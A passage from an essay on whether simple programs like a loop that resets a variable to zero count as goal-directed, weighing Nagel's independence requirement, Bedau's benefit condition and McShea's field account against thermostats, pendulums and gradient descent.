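| It gets past a barrier | Yes, by jumping | Yes, by jumping | No | Not from 10 | Draughts only, if the heater is strong enough | Yes |
| It succeeds in environments not known in advance | No | No | No | No | To a small extent | If it can learn |
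| It adapts when its actions have different effects | No | No | No | No | No | If it can learn |
| It has effects far away | Depends on what reads x | Depends on what reads x | Depends on what reads x | Depends on what reads the estimate | Across a room | Across a valley |
| It achieves more bits than its own length | Yes, at 64 bits | Only for a wide enough variable | Yes, at 64 bits | No | No | No, for a single valley |
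| A goal describes it better than a rule does | No | No | No | No | Borderline | Yes, if rules must be quick to calculate |

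## Nagel's independence requirement for goal-directed systems

Philosophers of science faced a version of the reset objection decades before Flint. To explain what a falcon, a kidney and a heat-seeking missile have in common without supposing that all three have intentions, they proposed that each reliably reaches or keeps some state despite disturbance. But this description also covers a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher at Columbia University, tried to exclude the marble by adding a condition on how a system's variables relate to one another. Whether his condition also excludes the reset depends on how one lists the program's variables.

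### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed studying any object through its input and output. Input is any outside event that modifies the object, and output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The three men associated purpose with negative feedback, in which a system's output returns as input and restrains further output. A heater with a thermostat works this way, because the warmth it produces eventually switches it off.

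The reset has no feedback, because it never reads x. The clamp, the halving rule and the square-root program all read x before changing it, so requiring feedback would exclude only one of the three trivial programs. A programmer could also make the reset meet the requirement by rewriting it as `if x != 0: x = 0`, which reads x but produces the same result.

Later writers concentrated on behaviour. Richard Braithwaite emphasized that a goal-directed system reaches its goal under varied conditions, and Gerd Sommerhoff defined adaptation partly by what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) groups their theories with Nagel's as "system-property" theories, which try to explain goals by how a system works, without mentioning purposes. In its basic form, such a theory requires a system to be plastic and persistent. A system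 is plastic if it reaches an outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if, within some range of disturbances, it compensates in ways that keep it on course for that outcome.

These requirements resemble Flint's clauses about the basin of attraction and perturbations. The looped reset is plastic, and it is also persistent if overwriting x counts as a compensating change.

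### Nagel's scheme

Nagel called a goal-directed system "directively organized" in *The Structure of Science* (1961), and returned to the subject in *Teleology Revisited* (1977). One of his examples is the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90% water. His scheme applies to it as follows:

1. Choose a goal state, here a water content of about 90%.
2. List the variables that the goal state depends on. These include how fast water enters the blood from drinking, how fast the muscles release water into it, and how fast the kidneys remove it.
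3. Suppose that one variable changes in a way that would end the goal state if nothing else changed.
4. Check whether other variables then change so as to preserve or restore the goal state.

Suppose, for illustration, that the muscles release 5 units of water an hour and the kidneys remove 5, so the water content stays constant. If drinking adds 3 units an hour, the water content starts to rise. It levels off if the kidneys remove 8 units an hour, or if they remove 7 and the muscles release only 4. To bring it back to 90%, the kidneys must temporarily remove a little more water than the muscles and drinking add.

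Nagel also required the variables to be independent. At any given moment and within certain limits, the value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others. The kidneys could physically keep removing 5 units while 8 are coming in, and the water content would rise. Independence therefore means that the compensating change might not have happened, so we can ask what in the system causes it.

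### The marble and the pendulum

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) traces the independence requirement to Sommerhoff. Nagel added it so that a marble in a bowl would not count as goal-directed. The marble is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it rolls back after a push. A pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind also has both properties. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem.

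Nagel considered counting all such systems as goal-directed, but then the term would describe "well nigh all processes" and he thought the concept would be superfluous. Bedau adds that counting them all would also assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but a broken sensor makes it hold the room at 30, the room persistently returns to 30, so 30 would count as the goal.

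The independence requirement seems to exclude the pendulum because, as long as gravity and the pendulum stay the same, its displacement determines the force that brings it back. This force is about 17% of the bob's weight at 10 degrees from the vertical and 50% at 30 degrees. Similarly, the steepness at each point in a given bowl determines the force that brings a marble back.

A thermostat meets the independence requirement if the variables are the outside temperature and the heater's output. If a heater that runs all the time can keep a house 30 degrees warmer than the air outside, then to hold the house at 20 degrees it must run half the time when the outside temperature is 5 degrees and four-fifths of the time when the outside temperature is −4. But at any single moment, the heater may be on or off at either temperature. Flint's robot also meets the requirement, because a given position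 of the ball is compatible with many positions of the robot's arm.

The reset seems to fail Nagel's requirement. If someone changes x from 0 to 37, the program overwrites x, and no other variable changes to make up for the disturbance. The halving rule and the clamp fail for the same reason. So the requirement, unlike any of the conditions on varied behaviour, appears to separate the three trivial programs from the thermostat and the robot.

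But Nagel's requirement puts gradient descent for the square root of two in the same class as the trivial programs. An estimate of 3, for instance, always gives a slope of 84, so the estimate determines its own correction, much as the marble's position determines the force on it. If the marble lacks a goal for this reason, then one-variable gradient descent does too.

### How the choice of variables changes the result

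One could argue that gradient descent meets Nagel's requirement if the slope counts as a separate variable. If the program stores the slope in its own memory cell, that cell could physically hold any number while the estimate is 3. Only the program makes it hold 84, just as only the thermostat's wiring makes the heater respond to the room's temperature. Changing the estimate then changes the slope, which corrects the estimate.

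The reset can pass in the same way if a programmer splits it into two steps:

```
e = x
x = x - e
```

Here e stores the error, the distance from x to 0. If someone changes x to 37 between passes, the next pass sets e to 37 and subtracts it from x, which returns x to 0. The program now has a disturbed variable and a compensating one, but x behaves as it did before.

A different one-line program passes without any extra steps:

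```
y = 10 - x
```

Suppose a loop's goal state is that x and y add up to 10. If x is 4 and y is 6, and someone changes x to 7, the loop changes y to 3. The disturbance in one variable produces a compensating change in the other, as Nagel's scheme requires, and no law of nature prevents the two memory cells from holding 7 and 6. Yet this program seems as trivial as the reset, and it does reset the quantity x + y − 10 to 0 on every pass.

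Gradient descent also meets the requirement once it has two variables to adjust. Suppose the objective is (x + y − 10)² and the step size is 1/4. Starting from x = 7 and y = 6, one step lowers each variable by 1.5, to 5.5 and 4.5, so the change in y compensates for part of the disturbance to x. It would be strange if gradient descent were goal-directed when it has two variables but not when it has one.

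The independence requirement excludes few programs with more than one variable, because the contents of two memory cells are hardly ever connected by laws of nature rather than by the program itself. A programmer can also usually add a variable without changing what the program achieves.

Nagel knew that the classification of a system as goal-directed can change. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a passage from Nagel's 1961 book about how physicists before Newton regarded a falling stone as goal-directed because they believed that bodies had natural places. Nagel left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an objective basis or can depend on how someone analyses a system's structure. Suppes adds that the independence Nagel needed is relative to the laws that scientists know, and that Nagel accepted this.

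### Which variables must be independent

Bedau argues that Nagel's requirement is unclear even for physical systems, because Nagel does not specify which variables must be independent. He tries several versions of the requirement, and a proposal by Robert Van Gulick based on complexity instead of independence, and finds that each misclassifies something. The last column of the table gives similar cases, not taken from his paper, that involve programs and thermostats.

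| Requirement | Case that it misclassifies | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Includes a pendulum on a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature | Includes a loop that divides x by a random number between 2 and 3 |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | Includes a steel pendulum above a magnet | Includes two separate loops that each halve x |
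| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood but not to each other | Excludes a heater and a cooler with a thermostat each |
| The disturbing variables are independent of the restoring ones | Excludes most systems that have goals | Excludes a thermostat whose heater responds to the room |
| The same, apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | Includes a marble in a bowl | Includes the reset |
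| The disturbance and the response are not simply and directly connected | Includes a very elaborate pendulum | Includes a reset that runs a hundred unnecessary steps first |

The fourth version fails because a working system's response has to depend on the disturbance. A heater would be useless if its output did not depend on the room's temperature. Nagel originally excluded the pendulum because its restoring force depends on its displacement, but the philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that the same is true of systems that do have goals.

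Nagel replied in 1977 with the fifth version, which he illustrated with the Watt governor. This device has weighted arms that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any arm position. The connection between speed and arm position therefore depends on how the machine is built and not only on the laws of nature.

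Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble. If someone slices the sides off the bowl, a pushed marble no longer rolls back. The bowl's shape is part of the system's structure, just as the linkage between the governor and the engine is. Nagel's distinction may still exclude Flint's example of a large planet that pulls in smaller ones, because the pull depends only on the masses and the distance between them. But it excludes neither the marble, which it was meant to exclude, nor the reset. If someone stops the reset's loop, x can stay at 37 indefinitely, so the connection between a disturbance and its correction comes from the running program.

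Van Gulick's proposal fits the intuition that a marble is too simple to have a goal. To test it, Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from the bob of another pendulum in a chamber without gravity. A waterfall outside the chamber powers an electromagnet beneath the pendulum, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the pendulum's length. Its parts interact in complicated, indirect ways, but it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum.

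### Goals that a system never reaches

Other critics argued that system-property theories are also too narrow. Israel Scheffler's example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. The cat has a goal but does not achieve it, so a theory that requires successful behaviour fails to account for the goal. Without this requirement, it is hard to identify the goal under the theory, because the crouching would fit other goals as well, and the cat would also pursue a bowl of cream if one appeared.

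Woodfield considered the natural repair on behalf of theorists like Braithwaite, which is to ask what would happen if a mouse appeared and nothing got in the way. Tugby objects that this repair needs an account of what counts as an obstacle. Nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the theory amounts only to the claim that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it. He suggests that goal-directedness may instead be a real disposition of some systems, one that we can't reduce to facts about what they would do.

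Flint's definition already covers what would happen from other starting points, so it can handle a robot that nobody has yet given a ball to move. It also avoids the circular treatment of obstacles, because it concerns only the perturbations the system can absorb. However, on this account, a system outside its basin has no target. When the square-root program starts at 30 and diverges, its programmer would say that it failed to find the root, but nothing in its behaviour during that run shows that the root was its target.

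Scheffler's question about which goal the cat has also arises for systems that succeed. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down each day, which keeps their light and, Wright believed, their oxygen supply roughly constant. Experimenters can separate these outcomes with artificial lights. If the plankton follow the lights, then constant light is the goal, and Wright called the oxygen supply the function of the behaviour. (Okasha notes that the movement more likely benefits the plankton by helping them avoid predators.) The same experiment works on a thermostat. If someone warms its sensor with a lamp, the heating stays off while the room gets cold, so the system is keeping the sensor's temperature constant.

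No such experiment can fully determine the reset's goal. A loop that keeps x at 0 also keeps it even and below 5, no matter how anyone interferes. Choosing 0 because it is the smallest target set is reasonable, but that choice is a convention, not an experimental result.

Okasha concludes that attempts to make the system-property theory work have arguably failed, and sees two alternatives. One is that a system with a goal contains an inner representation of the goal that helps produce its behaviour, for instance because the system compares the representation with its actual state. A thermostat's set temperature could be such a representation. The plain reset compares nothing, but the version that begins `if x != 0` compares x with 0, so a defender of this account would have to explain why that version doesn't have a goal.

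The alternative is that people project goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that people tend from a young age to see purpose where there is none. On this view, a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's growth into a frog belong together only because both remind us of someone pursuing an aim. The reset does not, so it would be a poor example of a goal-directed system. Bedau rejects a similar view, on which a system has a goal only relative to someone's interest in it. He points out that organisms nobody has discovered presumably have goals, and that caring about where a marble ends up does not give the marble a goal.

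### Requiring a benefit

Bedau's own response to the equilibrium problem is to require that a goal-directed system's behaviour benefit someone or something. A woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine, but a marble coming to rest need not benefit anyone. He then imagines an animal that keeps its balance by means of a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, where the object's motion contributes to the animal's goal of staying upright. Because this object moves exactly as the ordinary marble does, Bedau infers that the ordinary marble lacked a benefit rather than greater complexity.

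He allows that a system can also qualify if an appropriate person merely intended or believed its behaviour to be valuable. Even then, he presents value as necessary but not sufficient.

His condition would distinguish resets by their use. A loop that keeps clearing a password from memory could be part of a goal-directed system because it protects the computer's owner, but a loop that clears a spare memory cell for no reason could not. This may partly explain the reaction to Gleave's example, in which nobody has any use for the zero. Flint's tree would meet the condition, because Bedau thinks that plants have interests, but the black hole would not.

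However, the same condition makes optimization depend on facts that have no effect on how the system behaves. Suppose a fault in the robot's code makes it carry the ball to the top of the valley, which nobody wanted and which benefits nobody. The robot lifts the ball over barriers and recovers from pushes as well as before, but under Bedau's condition it would not have the goal of getting the ball there. System-property theorists generally separate a machine's goal from its designer's intentions. Tugby mentions an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener of a weapon that, contrary to its designer's wishes, is organized to kill innocent people. Anyone who wants to predict what the weapon will do has reason to describe it as directed at those people.

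### McShea's broad account

Some philosophers still defend a broad notion of goal-directedness. The biologist Daniel McShea's account, introduced in *Upper-directed systems* (2012), keeps plasticity and persistence but explains them by a larger structure around the system. He later called this structure a field. A conference abstract, *Field goals*, gives the example of a sunflower that follows the sun. The sun's rays surround and direct the flower, and its head would stop turning without them.

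The theory covers a great deal. An essay in the magazine *Aeon*, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, claims that the theory explains even falling rocks. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (2023), McShea argues that most evolutionary trends are goal-directed to some degree, although biologists generally deny that evolution has goals. McShea and Babcock criticize sharp divisions in this area by comparing them to the division between city and country. Someone from New York City considers Peekskill the country, but an Alaskan considers Fairbanks a big city, though it has about the same population.

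Treating optimization as a matter of degree offers a reply to Nagel's worry that a concept covering nearly everything would be superfluous. Every object has a temperature, but the concept of temperature is still useful because objects differ in temperature. The reply works only if the degrees are informative, but the reset scored more bits of optimization than the robot.

McShea suggests a different scale in *Freedom and purpose in biology* (2016), where he argues that persistent and plastic behaviour arises when a system is partly free to wander under local influences and partly directed by the field. A reset leaves x almost no freedom, because each pass erases everything that has happened to it. Whether a running computer counts as a field around its own memory cells is debatable, but we can still compare how far each program lets its variable wander. Suppose we add a small random push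 after every pass, equally likely to go up or down. Just after a push, the typical distance from the target is the size of one push for the reset, about 1.15 times that for the halving rule, and about 5.6 times that for the square-root program near its answer.

This ranks the programs as a critic of the reset would want. But a loop that multiplies x by 0.984 wanders as far as the square-root program does, because both correct the same fraction of the error on each pass.
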